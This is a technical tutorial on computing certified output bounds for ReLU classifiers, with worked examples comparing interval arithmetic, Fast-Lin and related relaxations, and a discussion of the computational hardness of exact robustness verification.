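# Certified output bounds for ReLU networks: explicit linear bounds and the Wong and Kolter convex outer bound

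## What an output bound certifies, and why unstable neurons make it hard

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A change to the input that a person would hardly notice can alter the prediction, and researchers call an input changed this way an adversarial example. Attack algorithms search for such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist, because a better attack may still succeed. An output bound is a number that the network's output cannot fall below for any input in a stated region. If the bound is high enough, it proves that no input in that region changes the prediction.

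Two papers at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning showed how to compute such bounds quickly for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of artificial neuron at the time. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network to get a closed formula for the output bounds. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) relaxed the network to a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and bounded its optimal value without solving it. In their standard forms, the two methods compute the same bounds through very different derivations.

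### The network, the ball and the margin

A ReLU is the function $\sigma(y)=\max(y,0)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A feed-forward ReLU network with $m$ layers alternates linear maps with ReLUs. Starting from the input $\phi_0=x$, it computes

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1} + b^{(k)} \quad (k=1,\dots,m), \qquad \phi_k=\sigma(z^{(k)}) \quad (k=1,\dots,m-1),$$

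where the matrices $W^{(k)}$ and vectors $b^{(k)}$ hold the weights and biases fixed in training. The output is $f(x)=z^{(m)}$, one score per class, with no ReLU after the last layer. The entry $z^{(k)}_r$ is the pre-activation of neuron $r$ in layer $k$, the number that goes into its ReLU.

This layer numbering follows Weng and colleagues. Wong and Kolter count the input as layer 1, so their indices are one higher for everything except the weights and biases. They also put a hat on the values before the ReLU.

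| Quantity | Notation used here | Notation with the input as layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weight matrices | $m$ | $k-1$ |
| Input | $x=\phi_0$ | $x=z_1$ |
| $i$-th weights and biases | $W^{(i)}, b^{(i)}$ | $W_i, b_i$ |
| Values before the $i$-th ReLU layer | $z^{(i)}$ | $\hat z_{i+1}$ |
| Values after the $i$-th ReLU layer | $\phi_i$ | $z_{i+1}$ |
| Output scores | $z^{(m)}$ | $\hat z_k$ |

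The region of interest is the perturbation ball $B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)$, the set of all inputs $x$ with $\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon$. The norm determines what counts as a small change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so every pixel of an image may change a little. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm limits the ordinary Euclidean distance from $x_0$.

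Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts at $x_0$, and let $j$ be a rival class. The margin against $j$ is $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. A positive lower bound on the margin over the whole ball certifies the prediction against $j$, and the prediction is safe on the ball once this holds for every rival. Both papers bound the margin directly, because subtracting an upper bound on $f_j$ from a lower bound on $f_c$ can give a value lower than any margin the network produces on the ball, since the two worst cases may lie at different inputs. Weng and colleagues replace the last weight matrix with the single row $W^{(m)}_{c,:}-W^{(m)}_{j,:}$ and change the last bias in the same way, so that the margin is the network's only output.

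The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ at which a method proves that the margin over every rival class stays positive. The bound depends on $\varepsilon$ in too complicated a way to give a simple formula for this radius, so Weng and colleagues use binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ when the bound is positive and lowering it when it is not. The certified radius is at most the true radius, which is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. For a whole test set, the robust error bound is the share of inputs that a method fails to certify. It is an upper limit on the error that any attack within the ball can cause.

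### Stable neurons leave an affine function

Suppose a method has proved pre-activation bounds $l\le z^{(k)}_r\le u$ that hold for every input in the ball. If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on and its ReLU changes nothing. If $u\le 0$, the neuron is always off and outputs zero. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is unstable, because some inputs in the ball may switch it on and others off. Loose bounds can classify a neuron as unstable even though no input in the ball switches it, so the number of unstable neurons depends partly on the method that computed the bounds.

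When no neuron is unstable, the problem is easy. Each ReLU layer then acts on the ball as multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. With the margin as its output, the network collapses to

$$a^\top x + \text{constant}, \qquad a^\top = W^{(m)}D^{(m-1)}W^{(m-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

A function of this form, linear apart from a constant, is called affine. Its minimum over the ball is its value at the centre minus $\varepsilon\|a\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this norm is $\|a\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$, because the worst input moves each coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. Some input in the ball attains this minimum, so the bound is exact. Wong and Kolter note that their relaxation is also exact for any neuron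 whose two bounds have the same sign. All the looseness in either method starts at the unstable neurons.

### Interval arithmetic and a running example

The simplest way to get pre-activation bounds is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from layer to layer. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a paper that applies bounds of this kind to wireless image transmission, write out the rule. Split a weight matrix into its positive part $W^+$ and its negative part $W^-$. If the layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, then

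$$l = W^+\underline{x} + W^-\overline{x} + b, \qquad u = W^+\overline{x} + W^-\underline{x} + b.$$

The split is necessary because an input with a negative weight contributes least when it is largest. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between $\sigma(l)$ and $\sigma(u)$, which become the input bounds for the next layer.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows what this costs. Take the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around 0, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and suppose that the margins against two rivals are

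$$g = 0.5+\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2), \qquad h = 2.5-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(x_1-x_2).$$

Both pre-activations range over $[-2,2]$, so both neurons are unstable. With only two neurons, we can find the exact minimum of $h$ by checking every combination of on and off. With both on, $h=2.5-2x_1$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $x_1=1$. With only the first on, $h=2.5-x_1-x_2$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $(1,1)$. By symmetry, the minimum with only the second on is also 0.5, at $(1,-1)$. With both off, $h=2.5$. The true minimum of $h$ is therefore 0.5. The margin $g$ also has a true minimum of 0.5, which it reaches wherever both neurons are off, such as at $(-1,0)$. Both minimums are positive, so the prediction is safe against both rivals.

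Interval arithmetic puts each ReLU's output in $[0,2]$. For $g$, the worst case has both outputs at 0, which gives 0.5, the exact answer. For $h$, the worst case has both outputs at 2, which gives $2.5-4=-1.5$. No input in the ball produces that combination, because $x_1+x_2=2$ only at $(1,1)$ and $x_1-x_2=2$ only at $(1,-1)$. Interval arithmetic includes it anyway because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same inputs.

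The same loss shrinks the certified radius. On a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around 0, the true minimum of $h$ is $2.5-2\varepsilon$, which stays positive up to a radius of 1.25. The interval bound is $2.5-4\varepsilon$, which stays positive only up to 0.625, half the true radius.

This kind of error can occur without unstable neurons. If the centre moves to $(1,0)$ and the radius shrinks to 0.2, both pre-activations lie in $[0.6,1.4]$, so both neurons are always on and $h$ equals $2.5-2x_1$ throughout the ball. The affine formula gives the exact minimum, $0.5-0.2\cdot 2=0.1$. Interval arithmetic subtracts 1.4 twice and gives a lower bound of $-0.3$. Methods that keep each neuron as a linear function of the input, as both 2018 methods do, avoid this error completely. Le and colleagues describe interval propagation as the fastest and loosest of the standard methods, with bounds that often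 become useless on deep networks.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some input in the ball changes. Interval arithmetic is sound even though it fails on $h$. Its bound of $-1.5$ neither proves nor disproves the property, so a verifier that relies on it returns "unknown". A complete method, given enough time, always either proves the property or produces a real counterexample. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and the Wong and Kolter bound are all sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers often use such bounds within a branch-and-bound search to discard cases early.

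### How hard the exact answer is

The hand calculation for $h$ is a small example of a complete method. The method fixes each unstable neuron as on or off, which makes the network affine on the part of the ball where that choice holds. When the ball is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, minimising the margin over that part is a linear program. The smallest minimum over all the choices is the exact minimum margin over the ball. Two unstable neurons give four linear programs, and $r$ of them give up to $2^r$.

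*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete verifier that tries to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairing them later. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when the repairs fail. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Weng and colleagues note that checking one data point on a network of this size can take a few hours.

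Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every question in the class. The question here is whether some input in the region produces a forbidden output, such as a margin of zero or less, and certifying a prediction means proving that the answer is "no".

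The claim was right, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that the question belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a bad input and running the network on it. That works only if some bad input has a short enough description, and they gave no argument that one does. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and standard theory guarantees a solution of polynomial size.

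The hardness proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each join at most three variables or negated variables by "or". A network can represent a clause of three variables with $1-\sigma(1-x_1-x_2-x_3)$, which is 1 if at least one of the three 0/1 inputs is 1 and is 0 otherwise. But if the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, setting them all to one half makes every three-variable clause equal 1, even when the formula has no solution. The reduction therefore has to force the inputs to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that the method Katz and colleagues used for this still allowed spurious solutions. They repaired it and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

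They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Neurons that are always on or always off over the perturbation ball don't count toward this limit, because they are already affine there. The running time of the case-by-case method is therefore exponential only in the number of unstable neurons, and a larger ball usually has more of them.

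Weng and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.1 that even approximating the true radius is hard for the $\ell_1$ norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates it within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ for every network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Their proof starts from the set-cover problem: given $n$ elements and $d$ sets, find the fewest sets that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, each starting at 0, and raising an input to 1 means choosing that set. One hidden node per element detects whether a chosen set contains it, and the output turns positive only when every element is covered. Each chosen set adds 1 to the $\ell_1$ distance, so the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the output equals the number of sets in the smallest cover. Fractional inputs would again break this equality, since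 two inputs raised halfway could together make an element count as covered. An extra layer prevents this by ignoring every input below $1-1/d$. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ unless P = NP, so the same limit applies to the radius.

In the construction, $n$ counts elements, and the network for real inputs has more neurons than elements, though only by a polynomial factor. The limit therefore still grows with the logarithm of the network's size, but showing that the factor in front of the logarithm is exactly 1 needs a further argument. The theorem is also a worst-case result for one norm, and a trained image classifier need not resemble a set-cover instance.

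Weng and colleagues also proved a stronger statement, Corollary 3.2, which rules out the same approximation even for algorithms that take $2^{o(n^c)}$ time, for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{\delta n}$ for some constant $\delta>0$. ETH was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that beats every such bound, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in the proof language Lean 4. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Corollary 3.2 therefore no longer gives a lower bound on verification time. Theorem 3.1 still holds because it assumes only that P ≠ NP, and the NP-completeness result is also unaffected.

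Something close to the corollary can probably be recovered. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, only slightly below exponential. It proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\epsilon}}$, for any constant $\epsilon>0$. It also proves that polynomial-time reductions from 3SAT, including those that establish limits on approximation, still yield lower bounds under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. Corollary 3.2 does not specify its exponent $c$, so a bound of nearly the same form should follow. This is an inference from the paper's general theorem, since the paper does not treat ReLU networks.

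The refutation also does not make exact verification faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, in a model that keeps only the main terms of the running time, that no algorithm of this type gives a speedup on general 3SAT instances with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

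## Explicit bounds from two parallel lines per neuron

The case-by-case method is exact, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Fast-Lin avoids this by bounding each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, which leaves only an affine function to minimise over the ball.

### Two lines with the same slope

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds $l<0<u$, let $d=u/(u-l)$ be the chord slope, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues bound the ReLU by two lines of this slope:

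$$d\,y\le\sigma(y)\le d\,(y-l)\qquad\text{for } l\le y\le u.$$

The upper line is the chord itself, running from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin.

The lower inequality takes two cases. If $y\ge 0$, then $dy\le y=\sigma(y)$ because $d<1$. If $y<0$, then $dy<0=\sigma(y)$. The upper inequality also takes two. If $y\le 0$, then $y-l\ge 0$, so $d(y-l)\ge 0=\sigma(y)$. If $y>0$, then

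$$d(y-l)-y=\frac{-l\,(u-y)}{u-l}\ge 0,$$

because $-l$ is positive and $y$ is at most $u$. The lower line is valid for every $y$, but the upper line is valid only between $l$ and $u$, so the method needs proven pre-activation bounds before it can draw the lines.

The vertical distance between the lines is $-dl$ everywhere. The upper line touches the ReLU's graph only at $l$ and $u$, and the lower line touches it only at 0. The lower line is negative to the left of 0, reaching $dl$ at $y=l$, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This is why interval arithmetic sometimes gives a better bound.

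Other researchers arrived at the same relaxation in 2018. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, treat Fast-Lin as equivalent to the verifiers DeepZ and Neurify and to Wong and Kolter's method.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, output $j$ is

$$f_j(x)=\sum_r W^{(2)}_{j,r}\,\sigma(z_r)+b^{(2)}_j,\qquad z_r=W^{(1)}_{r,:}x+b^{(1)}_r.$$

Adding the lower bounds on each term gives a lower bound on the sum. Each term's lower bound comes from the neuron's lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and from its upper line if the weight is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. An upper bound on the output uses the opposite choices.

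Set $d_r=1$ for a neuron that is always on and $d_r=0$ for one that is always off. The lower bound is then

$$f^L_j(x)=\sum_r W^{(2)}_{j,r}d_r z_r\;-\sum_{\substack{r\text{ unstable}\\ W^{(2)}_{j,r}<0}} W^{(2)}_{j,r}d_r l_r\;+\;b^{(2)}_j .$$

The upper bound $f^U_j$ has the same form, except that its second sum runs over the positive weights. The first sum, which is the only part that depends on $x$, is the same in both bounds.

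In the running example, the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around 0 gives both pre-activations the range $[-2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon]$. The chord slope is therefore $\tfrac12$, and the lines are $y/2$ and $y/2+\varepsilon$. The margin $g=0.5+\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ has positive weights, so both neurons take the lower line:

$$g\;\ge\;0.5+\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}=0.5+x_1\;\ge\;0.5-\varepsilon .$$

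The margin $h=2.5-\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ has negative weights, so both neurons take the upper line:

$$h\;\ge\;2.5-2\varepsilon-x_1\;\ge\;2.5-3\varepsilon .$$

$x_2$ cancels in both sums, which never happens in interval arithmetic. At radius $\varepsilon=1$ both bounds equal $-0.5$, so Fast-Lin certifies neither margin, although both true minimums are 0.5. The bound on $g$ stays positive up to a radius of 0.5 and the bound on $h$ up to $5/6$.

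### Any number of layers

For a deeper network, Fast-Lin applies the same rule backwards from the output. It needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden layer. The output is a weighted sum of the ReLUs in layer $m-1$. Replacing each ReLU with the appropriate line leaves an expression linear in the outputs of layer $m-2$, with new weights and a new constant. This expression has the same form as the original output, so the signs of the new weights determine which lines to use in layer $m-2$. After $m-1$ rounds, only a linear function of $x$ remains. Each replacement gives an inequality that holds throughout the ball, so the final function is a valid bound there too.

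Four families of matrices record the result. The diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ holds the slopes of layer $k$:

$$D^{(k)}_{r,r}=\begin{cases}u^{(k)}_r/(u^{(k)}_r-l^{(k)}_r) & \text{if neuron } r \text{ is unstable},\\ 1 & \text{if it is always on},\\ 0 & \text{if it is always off}.\end{cases}$$

The matrices $A^{(k)}$ accumulate the weights and slopes from the output back to layer $k$:

$$A^{(m-1)}=W^{(m)}D^{(m-1)},\qquad A^{(k-1)}=A^{(k)}W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)},\qquad D^{(0)}=I.$$

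The entry $A^{(k)}_{j,r}$ is the coefficient of the pre-activation $z^{(k)}_r$ in the bound on output $j$. Since an unstable neuron's slope is positive, this coefficient has the same sign as the weight on that neuron's ReLU, so its sign identifies the correct line. The matrices $T^{(k)}$ and $H^{(k)}$ mark the neurons that take the upper line, whose formula contains the extra term $-dl$:

$$T^{(k)}_{r,j}=\begin{cases}l^{(k)}_r & \text{if } r \text{ is unstable and } A^{(k)}_{j,r}>0,\\ 0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad H^{(k)}_{r,j}=\begin{cases}l^{(k)}_r & \text{if } r \text{ is unstable and } A^{(k)}_{j,r}<0,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

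Collecting the terms gives the two explicit functions that bound the network:

$$f^U_j(x)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}x+b^{(m)}_j+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\bigl(b^{(k)}-T^{(k)}_{:,j}\bigr),$$

$$f^L_j(x)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}x+b^{(m)}_j+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\bigl(b^{(k)}-H^{(k)}_{:,j}\bigr).$$

### The closed form for any norm

The remaining task is to minimise $f^L_j$ and maximise $f^U_j$ over the ball. Write $x=x_0+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$. Hölder's inequality states that $|a^\top\delta|\le\|a\|_q\|\delta\|_p$ when $1/p+1/q=1$, and for every vector $a$ some $\delta$ in the ball attains equality, with either sign. The linear term therefore moves by exactly $\varepsilon\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\|_q$ in each direction, which gives

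$$\gamma^L_j=\nu_j+\mu^-_j-\varepsilon\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\|_q,\qquad \gamma^U_j=\nu_j+\mu^+_j+\varepsilon\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\|_q,$$

where

$$\nu_j=A^{(0)}_{j,:}x_0+b^{(m)}_j+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}b^{(k)},\quad \mu^-_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}H^{(k)}_{:,j},\quad \mu^+_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}T^{(k)}_{:,j}.$$

The number $\nu_j$ is the output at $x_0$ of a linear network that multiplies each pre-activation by its slope where the original network applies a ReLU. The correction $\mu^-_j$ is never positive and $\mu^+_j$ is never negative. Subtracting one bound from the other shows where the looseness enters:

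$$\gamma^U_j-\gamma^L_j=2\varepsilon\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\|_q+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\ \sum_{r\text{ unstable}}\bigl|A^{(k)}_{j,r}\bigr|\,\bigl|l^{(k)}_r\bigr|.$$

The first term is the range of the linear network over the ball. Each unstable neuron adds its own amount, scaled by its influence on the output.

The norm enters the calculation through $q$ alone, both in the final term and in the pre-activation bounds. For the margin $h$, whose final coefficients are $A^{(0)}=(-1,0)$, the results are:

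| Ball | $q$ | Range of each pre-activation | Interval bound | Fast-Lin bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | $\pm 2\varepsilon$ | $2.5-4\varepsilon$ | $2.5-3\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | 2 | $\pm\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ | $2.5-(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\varepsilon$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\infty$ | $\pm\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\varepsilon$ | $2.5-2\varepsilon$ |

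A second hidden layer shows the recursion at work. Keep the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, feed the two ReLUs into a single new neuron with pre-activation $z=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)-1$, and let the margin be $1.5-\sigma(z)$. The one-layer rule gives $x_1-1\le z\le x_1+1$, so $z$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and the new neuron is unstable with slope $\tfrac12$. Working backwards,

$$A^{(2)}=-\tfrac12,\qquad A^{(1)}=\bigl(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14\bigr),\qquad A^{(0)}=\bigl(-\tfrac12,0\bigr).$$

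Every coefficient on a ReLU is negative, so the bound uses the upper line for all three neurons, and every entry of $H$ is $-2$. Then $\nu=1.5+\tfrac12=2$ and $\mu^-=-1-1=-2$, so the bound is $2-2-\tfrac12=-0.5$. Interval arithmetic gives $-1.5$. The true minimum is 0.5, because the two ReLUs never sum to more than 2.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) explains the formula in terms of adversaries acting on a linear network. Choosing any point between the two parallel lines replaces $\sigma(z_r)$ with $d_rz_r+\delta_r$, where $\delta_r$ may be any number from 0 to $-d_rl_r$. The relaxed network is then linear, with one adversary perturbing the input and another at each unstable neuron adding $\delta_r$. Because of this linearity, each adversary's best choice does not depend on the others', and summing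 their effects gives $\gamma^L_j$. The closed form is therefore the exact worst case for these independent adversaries, but it is pessimistic about the real network, where the input determines every ReLU's output.

The bound equals the true minimum if the lines agree with the ReLUs at the input that minimises $f^L_j$. This happens when, in the real network run on that input, every unstable neuron on its upper line has pre-activation $l$ or $u$, and every unstable neuron on its lower line has pre-activation 0.

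Zhu and colleagues show that this can happen even with unstable neurons. Their network computes $x_2-|x_1|$ as $-\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(-x_1)+\sigma(x_2)-\sigma(-x_2)$. On the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.2 around $(0.1,0.6)$, the first two neurons are unstable. The minimising input is $(0.3,0.4)$, which puts the first neuron's pre-activation at its upper limit of 0.3 and the second's at its lower limit of $-0.3$. Fast-Lin returns the true minimum, 0.1, while interval arithmetic returns 0.

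### What the shared slope saves

For each unstable neuron, the upper bound on an output uses one of the neuron's two lines and the lower bound uses the other. When the two lines have the same slope, they differ only in their constants, so both bounds use the same matrix $A^{(k)}$ and only $T$ and $H$ differ.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a generalisation called CROWN that allows a neuron's two lines to have different slopes. The coefficient of a pre-activation then depends on which line is used, so CROWN computes one family of matrices for upper bounds and another for lower bounds. In their timings on large ReLU networks, CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, roughly as expected from computing a second family of matrices.

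Another advantage of equal slopes is that Fast-Lin can reuse the matrices that bounded one layer when it bounds the next. Its $D^{(k)}$ is fixed once the pre-activation bounds of layer $k$ are known, so multiplying each matrix for layer $k$ on the left by $W^{(k+1)}D^{(k)}$ gives the corresponding matrix for layer $k+1$. With unequal slopes, the right slope for a neuron depends on the sign of its weight, which can differ from one output to the next. Zhu and colleagues point out that CROWN therefore needs a separate copy of the slopes for every neuron it bounds.

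### The algorithm

Given an input $x_0$ with predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$, Fast-Lin proceeds as follows.

1. Replace the last layer with the difference between its rows for $c$ and $j$, which makes the margin the only output.
2. Choose a trial radius $\varepsilon$.
3. Bound the first layer. Its pre-activations are affine in $x$, so the limits $W^{(1)}_{r,:}x_0+b^{(1)}_r\pm\varepsilon\|W^{(1)}_{r,:}\|_q$ are exact.
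4. For each later layer $k$, treat its pre-activations as the outputs of a $k$-layer network. Build $D^{(k-1)}$ from the bounds of the layer before, update the matrices $A$, $T$ and $H$, and set $l^{(k)}=\gamma^L$ and $u^{(k)}=\gamma^U$.
5. At layer $m$, use the sign of the margin's lower bound to pick the next $\varepsilon$ in the binary search.

The certified radius of the prediction is the smallest result from running the search once for each rival. Fast-Lip, the same paper's method based on Lipschitz constants, also uses the layer-by-layer bounds from steps 3 and 4.

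The bounds must be computed layer by layer, starting from the first, because each layer's lines depend on that layer's bounds, which depend on the lines of every earlier layer. Looseness in an early layer widens the ranges in later layers, which makes more neurons there unstable and increases the distance between their lines.

Binary search assumes that a method that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every smaller one. Fast-Lin's bound does not always have this property, although robustness itself does. Consider the one-input margin $0.18-0.3x+\sigma(x-0.5)$ around $x_0=0$, where a neuron that stays on can supply the term $-0.3x$. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the unstable neuron has the range $[-1.3,0.3]$ and slope 0.1875, and the lower bound is $-0.00375$. At $\varepsilon=1$, its range is $[-1.5,0.5]$, its slope is 0.25, and the bound rises to 0.005, because the steeper lower line offsets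 more of the term $-0.3x$. Fast-Lin thus certifies radius 1 after failing at 0.8. The certificate is still sound, since a proof for a ball covers every smaller ball, but a binary search can stop short of the largest radius that the method could certify.

### How many operations it takes

For a network with $m$ layers, $n$ neurons per layer and $n$ outputs, Zhang and colleagues give a running time of $O(m^2n^3)$ for CROWN. Bounding layer $k$ takes $O(kn^3)$ operations, and summing over all $m$ layers gives the total. Fast-Lin's running time has the same order of growth, but it computes only one family of matrices.

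Multiplying full weight matrices takes most of the computation. Multiplying by the diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ takes only $n^2$ operations, as does each of the $m-1$ products of a row with a matrix needed for the final margin. If the input also has about $n$ coordinates, bounding hidden layer $k$ takes $k-1$ products of $n\times n$ matrices, so the hidden layers together need $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ such products. Nearly all the work therefore goes into the hidden layers' pre-activation bounds. Those bounds do not depend on the rival class, so at a fixed $\varepsilon$ an implementation can compute them once and check every rival with little extra computation. A new $\varepsilon$ changes the bounds and the slopes, so almost everything must be recomputed.

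Weng and colleagues describe the computation needed to form $A^{(0)}$ as comparable to forward propagation. This is accurate for a batch of $n$ inputs but not for a single one, because a forward pass on one input multiplies matrices by vectors and takes only about $mn^2$ operations. With seven layers of 1,024 neurons, one round of Fast-Lin needs 15 full matrix products, or about 16 billion multiplications, which is equivalent to about 2,200 forward passes. Interval arithmetic needs far less computation. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives the figure as four network evaluations, compared with the equivalent of $O(d)$ evaluations for linear bounds on an input with $d$ coordinates.

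An implementation can skip part of this work because the scheme that multiplies saved matrices on the left updates each column independently. One forward pass through the linear network gives $\nu$, as in Zhu and colleagues' version of the algorithm. After that, the implementation needs only the columns of $A^{(k)}$ for unstable neurons. The amount of computation then depends on the number of input coordinates and unstable neurons rather than on the full width.

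Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A backward pass may store a matrix linking any two layers, and these matrices can be large because a convolutional layer, which applies small filters across an image, can have tens of thousands of neurons. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset on a four-layer convolutional network.

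### Intervals are sometimes tighter

Researchers often say, without qualification, that linear bounds are tighter than intervals. In *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) write that Fast-Lin's bounds "are tighter than the corresponding IBP bounds" because Fast-Lin first finds linear bounds on the whole network. IBP, or interval bound propagation, is the standard name for interval arithmetic on networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current verification tool, likewise describes backward linear bounds as much tighter than plain intervals because they preserve the dependencies between neurons.

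Fast-Lin can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, as it does for the margin $g$. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 at every radius, which is exact, while Fast-Lin gives $0.5-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, Fast-Lin's worst case is $x_1=-1$, where the two lower lines sum to $-1$ although both ReLUs output 0. Interval arithmetic avoids this error because it bounds each ReLU's output below by 0.

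For networks with one hidden layer, an exact formula relates the two methods. Both start from the same first-layer bounds. Let $w_r$ be the weight of neuron $r$ in the margin. Then

$$\text{Fast-Lin bound}=\text{interval bound}+G-P,$$

$$P=\sum_{\substack{r\text{ unstable}\\ w_r>0}}w_rd_r|l_r|,\qquad G=\min_x\sum_r w_rd_rz_r(x)-\sum_r\min_x w_rd_rz_r(x),$$

with every minimum taken over the ball.

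We can see why by first bounding each neuron separately. For an unstable neuron with a negative weight, interval arithmetic and Fast-Lin both give $w_ru_r$, because the upper line passes through $(u_r,u_r)$. For an unstable neuron with a positive weight, interval arithmetic gives 0, while Fast-Lin's lower line gives $w_rd_rl_r$, which is negative. The two methods agree on stable neurons, so the penalty $P$ is the sum of these shortfalls. Fast-Lin then recovers the gain $G$ because it minimises over all the neurons at one common input, whereas interval arithmetic minimises each neuron over its own input. The minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the separate minimums, so $G$ is never negative.

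At $\varepsilon=1$, the gain is 1 for both margins. The penalty is 2 for $g$ and 0 for $h$, so Fast-Lin's bound is worse than the interval bound by 1 on $g$ and better by 1 on $h$. With one hidden layer, Fast-Lin can be worse than intervals only if some unstable neuron has a positive weight. It is always worse if the only neuron that affects the margin is unstable and has a positive weight, because joint minimisation then gains nothing.

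On ordinary trained networks, the parallel-line relaxation usually gives much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. Jovanović and colleagues plotted the share of inputs that each method certified against the radius, using a convolutional network trained in the normal way on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The area under this curve was 3.00 for the parallel-line relaxation and 0.73 for intervals. Many neurons depend on the same pixels, so their worst cases often can't occur together, but interval arithmetic counts all of them.

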